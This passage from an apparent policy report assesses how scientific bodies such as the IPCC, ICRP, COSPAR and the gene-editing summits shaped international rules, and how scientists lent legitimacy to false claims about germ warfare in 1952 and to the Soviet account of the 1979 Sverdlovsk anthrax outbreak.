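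WMO's governing bodies backed the plan for the IPCC in mid-1987, a year before the hot summer of 1988 and that year's climate conference in Toronto. Neither can have prompted the plan, although people often link them to the panel's creation. The panel first met in November 1988 and elected Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist from the old advisory group, as chairman. Governments approved the summaries of its first assessment in 1990, and the panel made line-by-line approval a formal rule in 1993.

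Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, also thinks American politics was decisive and that the United States probably wanted more control over any decision to act. The United States chaired the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used the position to argue that nothing further was urgent. Other countries had better reasons to want to be involved. Bolin told a sceptical colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

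### What approval adds and what it costs

The main benefit of government approval is wider acceptance. The number of countries attending IPCC sessions from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first session to 98 in 1995. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the talks on the climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated officials and made them more willing to negotiate. He said the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Ripert had chaired one of the panel's committees, though Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC himself, presents him as a witness with no stake in it.

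Approval also makes a finding harder to dispute later. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that governments are generally expected not to question an approved statement in other UN talks. In 1995 governments approved a statement that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on climate. The chief American negotiator then cited the science in arguing for a legally binding treaty.

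But a government can approve a text without accepting it. In 2018 the United States approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming and then had the minutes record that it did not endorse all the findings. At the next climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

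The IPCC's procedure is slow. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, chairman of the climate talks, publicly complained that the IPCC had postponed a workshop until October when his negotiators needed the results in August. Agrawala blames the repeated reviews, the effort to include developing countries, and the panel's intergovernmental status. The IPCC later introduced short technical papers, which took about six months to prepare and avoided line-by-line approval because they drew on reports that governments had already approved.

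The loss of frankness is harder to measure. At an approval session, which usually lasts a week, delegates propose changes and the authors judge whether the new wording still fits the evidence. Smaller groups discuss the worst disputes separately. Delegates generally cannot alter a statement without the authors' consent, but they can agree to delete it. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph of emissions by countries' income level and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both affected the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some authors said they had ended up with a summary written by policymakers rather than for them. In another dispute, authors kept a paragraph on climate justice in the summary by threatening to resign.

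De Pryck, who has observed IPCC sessions since 2014, nevertheless finds that most government comments make the text clearer. Agrawala suggested keeping line-by-line approval but requiring only a large majority, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. The designers of the UN's scientific panel on AI and of the International AI Safety Report have also had to choose between government approval and independence.

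### Why climate was harder

The IPCC's record suggests that government approval was not the main reason its assessments moved negotiations less than the ozone assessments did. Governments approved the summaries of all three IPCC working groups, yet the group on physical science influenced negotiations far more than the groups on impacts and responses. Agrawala attributes the difference to the greater uncertainty and the value judgements in the other two groups' subjects. Parson blames the weak work on responses partly on the near absence of industry experts. Haas leans towards a different explanation, that the ozone experts succeeded because governments left them alone. According to the political scientist Hannah Hughes, he doubts that the IPCC works as an epistemic community and has criticised its intergovernmental design.

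The number of producers mattered more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Du Pont alone made about a quarter. They could also expect to sell many of the substitutes. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country, and a coal company cannot easily switch to selling whatever replaces coal.

The cost of substitutes is a less straightforward explanation. Deep cuts in CFCs looked expensive in 1979, and people learned they were affordable largely because regulation forced companies to look for substitutes. Parson therefore thinks panels like the ozone one could help with climate if each took on a single manageable problem. He may be right about particular industries, but replacing most of the world's energy supply is a much larger task than replacing a family of chemicals, and governments knew this from the start. As Tolba's adviser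 Peter Usher put it, "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics".

The ozone convention also had stronger political support. Influential governments already wanted it before negotiations began, whereas climate had no such coalition in 1985. Agrawala thinks the scientific case for a climate convention was by then at least as strong as the one for ozone. He concludes that agreement may depend more on powerful governments and industries than on the quality of the assessments, and the comparison supports this.

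### Credit for the two regimes

The ozone assessments *changed the timing or feasibility* of the 1987 protocol by removing much of the disagreement about the science, but the 50 per cent cut came from bargaining. From 1990 the assessments *changed the terms*. Governments replaced the partial cut with a complete phase-out after scientists had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and the technology panel then showed how to phase them out faster. The higher rating, for changing the terms, would no longer hold if company or European files showed a firm decision to phase out CFCs before March 1988. Most of the credit belongs to bodies that governments and UN agencies had set up, and very little to independent societies.

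The IPCC *changed the timing or feasibility* of the 1992 climate convention. Within months of the IPCC's first session, before it had assessed anything, the UN General Assembly asked it for possible elements of a convention, so some governments were already interested. The IPCC's work gave negotiators a first draft of those elements and helped persuade doubtful governments to take part. There is no sign that it added limits governments would have left out. The earlier advisory group, in which ICSU had a third of the nominations, had *no visible effect* on the convention. Governments' negotiating instructions to their delegations in 1991 and 1992 would be the best check on both verdicts, particularly if they cited the IPCC's findings as a reason to sign.

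## What happens when scientists write the rules themselves?

In some technical fields, governments copy rules that scientists have already written, whereas diplomats go through the IPCC's summaries line by line. A rule usually becomes binding in three steps. First, a scientific body publishes a standard, which nobody has to obey. An international agency then adopts it, which gives it official standing. Finally, governments put it into national law, either by repeating its numbers or by citing it in a regulation. Courts can then punish employers for exceeding a limit that a committee of specialists chose years earlier.

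Scientists' influence is easier to trace when they write the rules themselves than when they try to influence a negotiation, because anyone can compare their text with the law. The comparison does not show what governments would have written on their own, but the rules in a country that declined to copy the standard may give a good idea.

### A radiation limit becomes law

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent society of radiation specialists, founded in 1928, that chooses its own members. Many of them have worked for governments. The membership list published with its 1990 recommendations (ICRP, 1991) includes a chairman from Argentina's atomic energy commission, a vice-chairman from a French nuclear research centre, and members from Moscow and Taiyuan, China.

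ICRP states its limits in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of effective dose. Specialists calculate an effective dose by weighting each organ's exposure by the harm it is likely to cause and adding up the results, so that one number can cover any kind of exposure. In 1977 the commission advised that no worker should receive more than 50 mSv a year. New studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors then suggested that radiation caused more cancer than the commission had assumed. In November 1990 it adopted what it called a completely new set of recommendations. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, gives the new limit as 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

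The commission estimated that 1,000 mSv gave a worker about a 4 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. Someone who received 50 mSv every year from the age of 18 to 65 would accumulate 2,350 mSv, which by simple multiplication gives a 9.4 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. At an average of 20 mSv a year, the chance is 3.8 per cent. The 4 per cent figure was a scientific estimate, but the view that workers could tolerate the lower risk and not the higher one was a value judgement. The climate advisers who proposed a limit on warming in 1987 drew criticism for making such a judgement. Radiation specialists had been making them for decades, and governments had mostly been content to let them.

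The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, took the second step. *Occupational Radiation Protection* explains that Article III of the IAEA's statute authorises it to adopt safety standards. In 1996 it published Basic Safety Standards containing the same limit, jointly with five other organisations, including the World Health Organization. It later produced a handbook for workplace doctors, which it described as consistent with both ICRP's recommendations and the 1996 standards (IAEA, 1998). The standards bind the IAEA and the projects it assists, but other users of radiation need not follow them until a government makes them law.

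The European Union did so almost at once. It had set radiation standards since 1959 under the Euratom treaty, which covers nuclear energy, and had amended them as the science developed, according to a European Parliament summary. Directive 96/29/Euratom, of May 1996, limited workers to 100 mSv over five consecutive years and 50 mSv in any one year, according to EU Monitor's summary of the rules. The directive took its measures of dose from ICRP's 1990 recommendations, according to an official commentary on EU Monitor's site. Member states had until May 2000 to write the directive into their own law. Britain did so with regulations in 1999 that set a normal limit of 20 mSv a year and kept the five-year average for special cases.

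China copied the limit in 2002, in a compulsory national standard called GB 18871. It allows a worker to receive an average of 20 mSv a year over five consecutive years, the same 100 mSv in total, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. In special circumstances, a regulator may extend the averaging period to ten years. The IAEA's standards include this exception but ICRP's limit does not, so the Chinese drafters evidently worked from the IAEA's version. Local rules then build on the national standard. Beijing's standard for radiation work outside hospitals, *非医疗机构放射性作业职业病危害防护管理规范* (Beijing Municipal Health Commission, 2025), cites GB 18871 without a date, so the latest version always applies and a revision of the national standard will automatically change the Beijing one.

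| Date | Text | Limit on a worker's effective dose | Who has to obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | ICRP recommendations | 50 mSv a year | Nobody |
| 1990 | ICRP recommendations | 100 mSv in five years, 50 mSv in any one year | Nobody |
| 1996 | IAEA Basic Safety Standards | Same as ICRP 1990 | The IAEA and projects it assists |
| 1996 | Directive 96/29/Euratom | Same as ICRP 1990 | EU member states, which must pass laws for employers |
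| 2002 | Chinese standard GB 18871 | Average of 20 mSv a year over five years, 50 mSv in any one year | Users of radiation in China |
| 2013 | Directive 2013/59/Euratom | 20 mSv a year, or up to 50 mSv in special circumstances | EU member states, which must pass laws for employers |

The rule in the last row is slightly stricter than ICRP's advice. Article 9 of the 2013 directive lets a regulator allow more than 20 mSv in a year only in special circumstances, and the five-year average still applies.

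Rules that copy a number can also keep it after the scientists have changed it. The Chinese standard of 2002 limited the dose to the lens of the eye to 150 mSv a year, which was ICRP's figure at the time. In 2011 ICRP cut this to an average of 20 mSv a year, after evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than it had thought. The EU included the new figure in its 2013 directive, but the Chinese standard would keep the old one until officials revised it.

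### The country that kept the old limit

The United States, by contrast, still allows workers to receive up to 50 mSv every year. Over five years this comes to 250 mSv, two and a half times the European or Chinese limit, although most workers receive far less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear energy, overhauled its radiation rules in May 1991, six months after ICRP had adopted the lower limit. But it had been preparing the overhaul since the 1980s, and the NRC acknowledges that the new rules followed ICRP's 1977 advice, with some exceptions.

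Cost may partly explain why the Americans never caught up. According to a report from the Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich countries, the US delegation to an international committee asked in 2009 how much it had cost to implement ICRP's 1990 recommendations. The committee was discussing how to apply the next set (NEA, 2019).

The NRC now wants to drop another part of the system. Besides obeying the limits, American nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that countries around the world have adopted (McDermott, 2026). In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed replacing this principle with specific steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit. It argues that the principle is too subjective, and it expects the change to save the nuclear industry about $9.5 million a year. President Trump, who wants to quadruple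 American nuclear capacity by 2050, had ordered the review.

His order also criticised the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is completely safe. The American Institute of Physics reports that the NRC would keep using the model anyway. If the model is right, reducing even a small dose prevents some harm. The NRC seems to be disputing the value of that benefit more than its existence, and governments are entitled to take that judgement of value back from scientists.

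ICRP *changed the terms* of radiation protection. Regulators in Brussels and Beijing were very unlikely to have independently chosen the same limit of 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The American limit shows that a government could accept a much higher one. Some countries would have tightened their rules anyway. Britain's radiation protection board, for example, had advised in 1987 that workers should average no more than 15 mSv a year. If European records showed that regulators had settled on 20 mSv a year before ICRP did, the verdict for Europe should be lowered to *changed the timing or feasibility*.

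### What counts as contaminating Mars?

Unlike ICRP, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which the International Council of Scientific Unions set up in 1958, has a treaty to interpret. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to explore other worlds without causing "harmful contamination" there, to avoid damaging the Earth's environment with material brought back, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The treaty does not define harmful contamination or specify which measures are appropriate. COSPAR had passed its first resolutions on the subject in 1964, and its planetary protection policy now supplies most of the missing detail.

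The main worry is that a spacecraft will carry bacteria to a place where scientists later look for life. COSPAR's current policy (2026) sorts missions into five categories by destination and type. Category I covers places of no direct interest for the origin of life. Category II includes missions to the Moon, which mainly have to document what they carry and where it ends up. Category III is for spacecraft that fly past or orbit a world they might seriously contaminate, such as Mars, and Category IV is for those that land on such a world. Category V covers missions that return to Earth.

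COSPAR sets measurable cleanliness limits for spacecraft going to Mars. Engineers swab the spacecraft, heat the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and count the microbes that survive and grow over the next three days. A lander that is not looking for life may carry up to 300,000 such spores on its surfaces. The limits apply to each mission for 50 years from launch, the period in which COSPAR prioritizes keeping Mars clean for biologists.

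The latest revision shows how quickly scientists can change a rule of this kind. Several moons and dwarf planets have oceans under their ice, but the old policy had specific rules only for Europa and Enceladus. The new policy puts every icy world in Category III unless the mission's team can justify a lower category. It also uses temperature, with a threshold of −28°C, to judge whether bacteria from Earth could multiply, because some salty water stays liquid at temperatures too cold for any known organism to reproduce. COSPAR's panel endorsed the text on 6 October 2025, and its governing bureau approved it a month later without needing a vote by diplomats.

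But governments were involved too. The panel's members include staff of the American, European, Russian, Chinese, Indian and Japanese space programmes, which would have to pay for the cleaning. COSPAR also credits reports from the US National Academies for several of its definitions, including the boundaries of the lunar polar regions where lander missions have to provide more documentation. An American scientific society has therefore drafted part of an international standard without any government negotiating it.

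COSPAR describes its planetary protection policy as voluntary and not legally binding, but the policy has acquired some official standing. According to a briefing on the National Academies website, the UN's space committee recognised COSPAR's long-standing role in guiding compliance with Article IX in 2017. NASA and the European Space Agency also write planetary protection into the requirements for their own missions, so their engineers have to follow it whatever its status in international law.

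Private missions are harder to control. Article VI makes each state responsible for authorising and supervising its companies, but this works only if the company discloses what it is launching. In April 2019 an Israeli lander, Beresheet, crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme cold and drought. An American non-profit, the Arch Mission Foundation, had added them without disclosing it beforehand, so regulators could not assess them. The tardigrades probably did no harm, since they could not reproduce there, and the policy did not forbid living things on the Moon.

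COSPAR *changed the terms* of the regime, although not the wording of Article IX. The evidence for this is a little weaker than for ICRP, because NASA was already sterilising some of its probes in the early 1960s, and any agency that wanted to find life on Mars had its own reason to avoid contaminating it. Without COSPAR there would probably have been several national standards instead of one, and perhaps none for countries that came to space later.

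### The space agencies write their own rules

Independent societies had less success with space debris. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that satellites would eventually collide and that the fragments would cause further collisions, even if nobody launched anything else. As Machoň recounts, the Czechoslovak astronomer Luboš Perek, who then ran the UN's space office, put the warning into a UN study the next year. COSPAR and the International Astronautical Federation followed with a joint study, which showed that only 5 per cent of the roughly 7,100 tracked objects in orbit were working satellites. The UN's scientific subcommittee on space put debris on its regular agenda in 1994.

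The societies wanted governments to prevent new debris and remove existing debris. But in 2002 the subcommittee gave the drafting to the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, whose members are space agencies. The agencies dealt only with prevention. Perek told Machoň that the agencies expected national delegations to reject removal because it was expensive and could interfere with military activities. The military concern is reasonable, because a spacecraft that can pull a dead satellite out of orbit can also pull down a working one.

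The UN's space committee endorsed the space debris guidelines in 2007 and left them non-binding. Under them, operators should design spacecraft to release little debris, move them out of crowded orbits when they stop working, and avoid destroying them deliberately.

That January, while the text was awaiting approval, China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The explosion created about 2,500 fragments and increased the amount of debris by about a quarter. China's space agency had belonged to the drafting committee since 1995, but membership gave it no control over the military. Experts from several of the societies then tried to get anti-satellite weapons onto the UN space committee's agenda. Governments replied that the subject belonged to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which has not produced a treaty on it. In November 2021, 14 years after the UN endorsed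 the guidelines, Russia destroyed a satellite and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Machoň thinks debris would probably never have reached the UN without the independent societies, though he admits he cannot prove it from his documents. This seems too strong, because the space agencies had set up their own debris committee in 1993, a year before the subcommittee put debris on its agenda, and they had valuable satellites to protect. The societies probably *changed the timing or feasibility* of the guidelines by getting the UN to discuss debris earlier. They had no visible effect on the terms, since governments left out the removal of old debris, the main thing the societies wanted beyond what the agencies would accept.

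### Why governments accept these texts

The simplest reason governments adopt the ICRP's limits is that someone else has already done the work. Few health ministries could calculate the dose from swallowing or inhaling each of several hundred radioactive substances. The Chinese standard includes long tables of these figures and cites the ICRP publications that contain the underlying models. A government that wanted different limits would have to redo many of the calculations and defend them to its own specialists.

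Governments also accept rules more readily when the people who will apply them helped to write them. Space agency staff sit on COSPAR's panel, and staff of state nuclear bodies sat on ICRP. These staff know what their employers can afford and can object to anything unworkable before publication. But they may also remove anything their employers would dislike, as the agencies did with debris removal. Wide acceptance is therefore weak evidence of influence, because the scientists may simply have asked for little.

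None of the three bodies can inspect anyone or impose a penalty. When a government has written one of their rules into law, its regulators and courts can enforce it on hospitals and companies. They can do little when the government itself wants to break a voluntary rule, as China and Russia did to test weapons.

### Gene editing without a treaty

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways the resulting children can pass on to their descendants. No worldwide treaty covers it. A 1997 European convention forbids it, but the United States, Britain and China have not joined. Scientists who wanted a common rule in the 2010s therefore could not build on a vague treaty duty, as COSPAR had done, and no agency was ready to adopt their text.

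In December 2015 the US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-affiliated society, held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Two of the twelve organisers worked for the Chinese Academy. In their statement, published by the National Academies as *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. They wrote that going further would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour, and that any clinical use would need proper regulation.

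The organisers acknowledged that each nation had the authority to make its own rules. They asked the academies to set up a permanent international forum. However, they could not require any government to act, and none had signed the statement.

In late November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that a Chinese scientist had ignored this advice. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls who had since been born. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to prevent him from passing it on, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

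He described his work at the summit on 28 November. The organisers called his claim "deeply disturbing" and asked for an independent assessment. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) criticised the weak medical reason for the work, the poor study design, the failure to protect the patients and the secrecy. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was not a host this time, although one of its institute directors was again an organiser.

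The same statement was more permissive than the first in one respect. The organisers still opposed any clinical use for the time being, but thought it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. Their conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects". They no longer asked for a broad consensus, and they expected public attitudes to differ between countries. A scientific society can relax its own rule in three years without consulting anyone else. This freedom is useful when the evidence improves, but it is less reassuring when the rule concerns what the public will accept.

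### How China responded

Chinese scientists condemned the experiment at least as quickly as foreign ones. More than 100 signed a public letter calling the experiment crazy. An ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it firmly opposed the work, and the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main federation of scientific societies, withdrew He from consideration for an award. The National Health Commission ordered an investigation on 26 November, before the summit's organisers issued their statement. The university dismissed He in January 2019, after provincial investigators reported that he had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

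The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. Health ministry regulations had prohibited the genetic manipulation of human embryos for reproduction since 2003, but the penalties were weak. The 2015 statement therefore added little to the rules Chinese researchers already faced.

China then changed its laws. Article 1009 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical principles, and forbids work that endangers health or harms the public interest. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that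 ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

The 2015 summit had *no visible effect* on these laws. China left its penalties unchanged for three years after the academies' statement, but changed them within about two and a half years of the scandal. The international condemnation of 2018 *lent legitimacy* to a crackdown that the Chinese authorities had already begun. The summit's rating could be higher if drafting papers for the criminal amendment showed that lawmakers had relied on the academies' conditions. The statement may also have deterred other researchers from trying what He Jiankui did, but such deterrence would leave very little evidence.

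## When did scientists only lend legitimacy?

Scientists do more harm by lending legitimacy when they cannot check what they endorse. Those who condemned He Jiankui's experiment in 2018 could at least judge it from his own account. But in 1952 a group of foreign scientists upheld a charge of germ warfare that was almost certainly false, and in the 1980s several American scientists found a false Soviet denial plausible.

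### A commission recruited by the accusers

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea accused the United States of dropping infected insects on its territory. China backed the charge two days later. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson denied it and asked the Red Cross to investigate. North Korea and China refused to admit the Red Cross, which they called politically biased, or the World Health Organization, which belonged to the United Nations, their enemy in the war. Weathersby's *Deceiving the Deceivers* shows from Soviet files that Moscow was looking for legal grounds to refuse a Red Cross visit before either ally had asked it for advice.

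Guo Moruo, president of both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Peace Committee, took the charge to the World Peace Council instead. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) describes the Council as a Soviet proxy. The Council's executive voted in Oslo in March to send scientists to China. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the Academy's physics institute, recruited them in Europe, travelled with them and joined their deliberations without a vote.

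The International Scientific Commission (1952) listed six full members, from Britain, France, Italy, Sweden, Brazil and the Soviet Union. The only bacteriologist among them was the Soviet member, Nikolay Zhukov-Verezhnikov, whom a Soviet official later identified as an agent of the state security ministry. The best-known member was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who was becoming a historian of Chinese science. People often call the group the Needham commission, although its members took turns as chair.

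Needham had not meant to be a member. Buchanan (2001), in *The Courage of Galileo*, found from Needham's papers that he had tried and failed to interest qualified British scientists. In June he agreed to go as a liaison officer and wrote to the president of the Royal Society that he lacked the expertise to be a member. By the end of August he had signed the findings as a member. He told the press he was 95 to 97 per cent sure of them.

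Needham had some reason to take the charge seriously. Japan had spread plague-infected fleas in China during the Second World War, and the United States had given the Japanese specialists immunity in exchange for their data. According to Kim (2024), he had investigated the Japanese attacks himself in 1944. He had also worked with many Chinese scientists during the war and trusted them.

### What the commission could check

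The commission questioned about 200 scientists and 400 other witnesses between June and August. Chinese and Korean specialists had prepared the case files, which filled most of the commission's appendices. The members did check some of this material. They found translation mistakes in earlier reports and rejected a claim that some of the insects belonged to groups unknown in the region. They also worked out that 12 of 18 species had appeared 6 to 14 weeks too early in the year, when snow was still on the ground.

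However, an entomologist can identify a dead fly's species but cannot tell whether it fell from an aeroplane. The commission depended on its hosts for that, and they did not let it visit the site of any new alleged attack. It met four captured American airmen who had confessed, but Needham did not ask to see them alone for fear of hurting their captors' feelings. In a commentary published with Weathersby's, Leitenberg reports that someone asked Needham what proof he had that a plague sample came from an unusual swarm of voles. Needham answered: "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

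### Twelve documents from Moscow

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from twelve Soviet documents, eleven of which date from April to June 1953, soon after Stalin's death. In one, the Soviet ambassador to North Korea, V. N. Razuvaev, wrote that Soviet advisers helped the North Koreans create false plague areas, arrange burials and obtain plague and cholera bacteria. In another, a security adviser named Glukhov wrote that the advisers set off explosions near the commission's lodgings and sounded false air-raid alarms to frighten it away. The commission recorded that air raids interrupted its meetings in Pyongyang, though American aircraft really were bombing the city at the time. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet government approved a message telling Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious".

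Historians have reason to be cautious about the documents. Somebody copied them by hand in a closed archive, so historians could not inspect the originals. Razuvaev and Glukhov were writing to the security chief, Lavrentii Beria, who was using the affair against a rival, and Soviet investigators often extracted false statements. Razuvaev also seems to say that the commission never visited North Korea, although it did. Weathersby still thinks the documents are genuine, partly because the Soviet leaders acted on them. They told their diplomats at the United Nations to drop the subject, and the three governments ended their campaign that spring.

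The case has become stronger since then. Leitenberg cites Russian archive records confirming that Soviet leaders discussed the matter in April 1953. He also prints a telegram of 24 June 1952, the day after the commission's first meeting, in which Mao asked Stalin for four Soviet specialists to help prepare its report. In 2013 a Chinese journal published a posthumous memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea. He wrote that his staff had found no victims of germ warfare in all of 1952, and that one of his assistants had fetched two tubes of plague bacteria from Shenyang.

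Some people still defend the charge, and China has never publicly withdrawn it. The historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman argued in 1998 that the United States had been building the capacity for such attacks and that Chinese health records were consistent with them, but admitted finding no direct evidence in American archives. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, an article on a York University website, objects that the documents came from an unidentified source through a right-wing newspaper. This objection was fair in 1998, but it does not explain Mao's telegram or Wu's memoir. Leitenberg adds that the United States had no biological weapon for use against people until the end of 1954.

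How the affair began is much less certain. Weathersby thinks that Chinese commanders sincerely reported attacks and that Mao continued the campaign after learning the reports were wrong. Leitenberg thinks any sincere alarm lasted about a week at most, and he suspects that somebody planted the insects. Chinese files from January and February 1952 could probably settle the question.

### Borrowing scientists on both sides

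In October 1952 the Soviet delegation asked the United Nations to issue the commission's findings as an official document, according to the UN Security Council's *Note Dated 1 October 1952*. British officials had worried about this since the summer. One wrote that the findings might persuade people because a biochemist of Needham's quality was unlikely to approve evidence that others could easily disprove.

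The officials therefore looked for scientists of their own. As Buchanan recounts, the Medical Research Council and the London School of Tropical Medicine politely refused to publish a refutation. The Royal Society also declined to make a statement, which officials noted its constitution prevented. But its officers were in secret contact with the Foreign Office, and two of its former presidents questioned the commission's competence in *The Times*. The British government was very probably right about the charges, but it wanted the Royal Society to denounce the findings without having offered it any means of investigating them. An independent society could refuse such a request, but the Chinese Academy was in no position to do so because its own president had carried the accusation abroad.

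The commission *lent legitimacy* to the charges. North Korea and China had made them four months before it met, and it confirmed their main claims. This assessment would not change even if the charges were proven true, because the two governments had committed themselves before the scientists arrived.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Such a leak would have pointed to a breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals.

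After years of asking to investigate, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was invited to Moscow in 1986, where he met four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and presented their account at the National Academy of Sciences and elsewhere. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. The Soviet deputy health minister at the time of the outbreak was a co-author of the written version.

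Much of what they said was true. The region's livestock had had anthrax since before 1917, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. During the outbreak, officials had burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and put up posters warning people not to eat it. New cases had appeared for almost six weeks, but limited evidence suggested that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within two to six days, so a continuing supply of contaminated meat looked more likely than a single leak.

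Meselson already leaned towards the meat explanation. He and three colleagues who heard the presentations thought the doctors had made a plausible case but needed to supply more evidence, including from autopsies. This response was more careful than Needham's, but the Americans had only the visitors' figures to go on, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

### Where the victims had been

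In May 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. Meselson's team reached the city the next month at the invitation of a local university. The team published its findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

The team wanted to learn where each victim had been when infected. It started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, and compared this with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their families. The researchers then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. The map put 60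 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five patients who were army reservists helped the researchers find the date. They lived and normally worked outside the strip but had attended classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom blew in that direction for the rest of the month. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern.

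Russian pathologists had already published autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. The new dates also explained why the outbreak had lasted so long, since one victim had fallen ill 43 days after the leak. Meselson and colleagues calculated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores could have caused all the cases. They could not say what had gone wrong at Compound 19. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

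Four of the people who signed this paper had found the meat account plausible in 1988, when they were just as capable as scientists but could not yet talk to the families.

### The Academy's other biologists

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1974, was an important early promoter of the secret weapons programme. Alibekov and other veterans of the programme recalled that he helped convince Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that genetic engineering had military uses. Brezhnev approved a large expansion of the work soon after his government signed the convention banning it.

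In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov had told the Academy's leaders that this same convention was one of Pugwash's successes. He may have been sincere, and most of the Academy's members probably knew nothing about the weapons. But the Academy's support for the treaty badly misled foreign scientists who took it as a sign that the Soviet Union would comply.

The doctors who toured the United States lent legitimacy to a denial that Moscow had been making since 1980. They had some success persuading scientists but little with the American government, which still suspected a leak.

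### Nobel laureates and the Senate

Western scientists have also endorsed agreements after governments settled the terms, usually with much better information. When the US Senate considered the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in October 1999, the American Physical Society and 32 Nobel laureates in physics supported it. The laureates wrote that the United States could maintain its warheads without test explosions if it paid for the necessary research. The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America issued a joint statement on how well the monitoring network could detect tests.

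The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, but on 13 October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans voted for it. Republican leaders had given the treaty's supporters about two weeks' notice of the vote. Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, had already quietly gathered enough votes to defeat it, so the scientists were trying to persuade senators who had mostly made up their minds.

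They also faced rivals whose opinions counted for more. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that they could not guarantee that the programme for maintaining warheads without testing would work. A senator who wanted a technical reason to vote no could cite the people responsible for the weapons. The National Academy of Sciences published a thorough study of the technical objections in 2002, almost three years after the vote.

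The endorsements *lent legitimacy* to a treaty that President Clinton had signed in 1996, and had no visible effect on its ratification.

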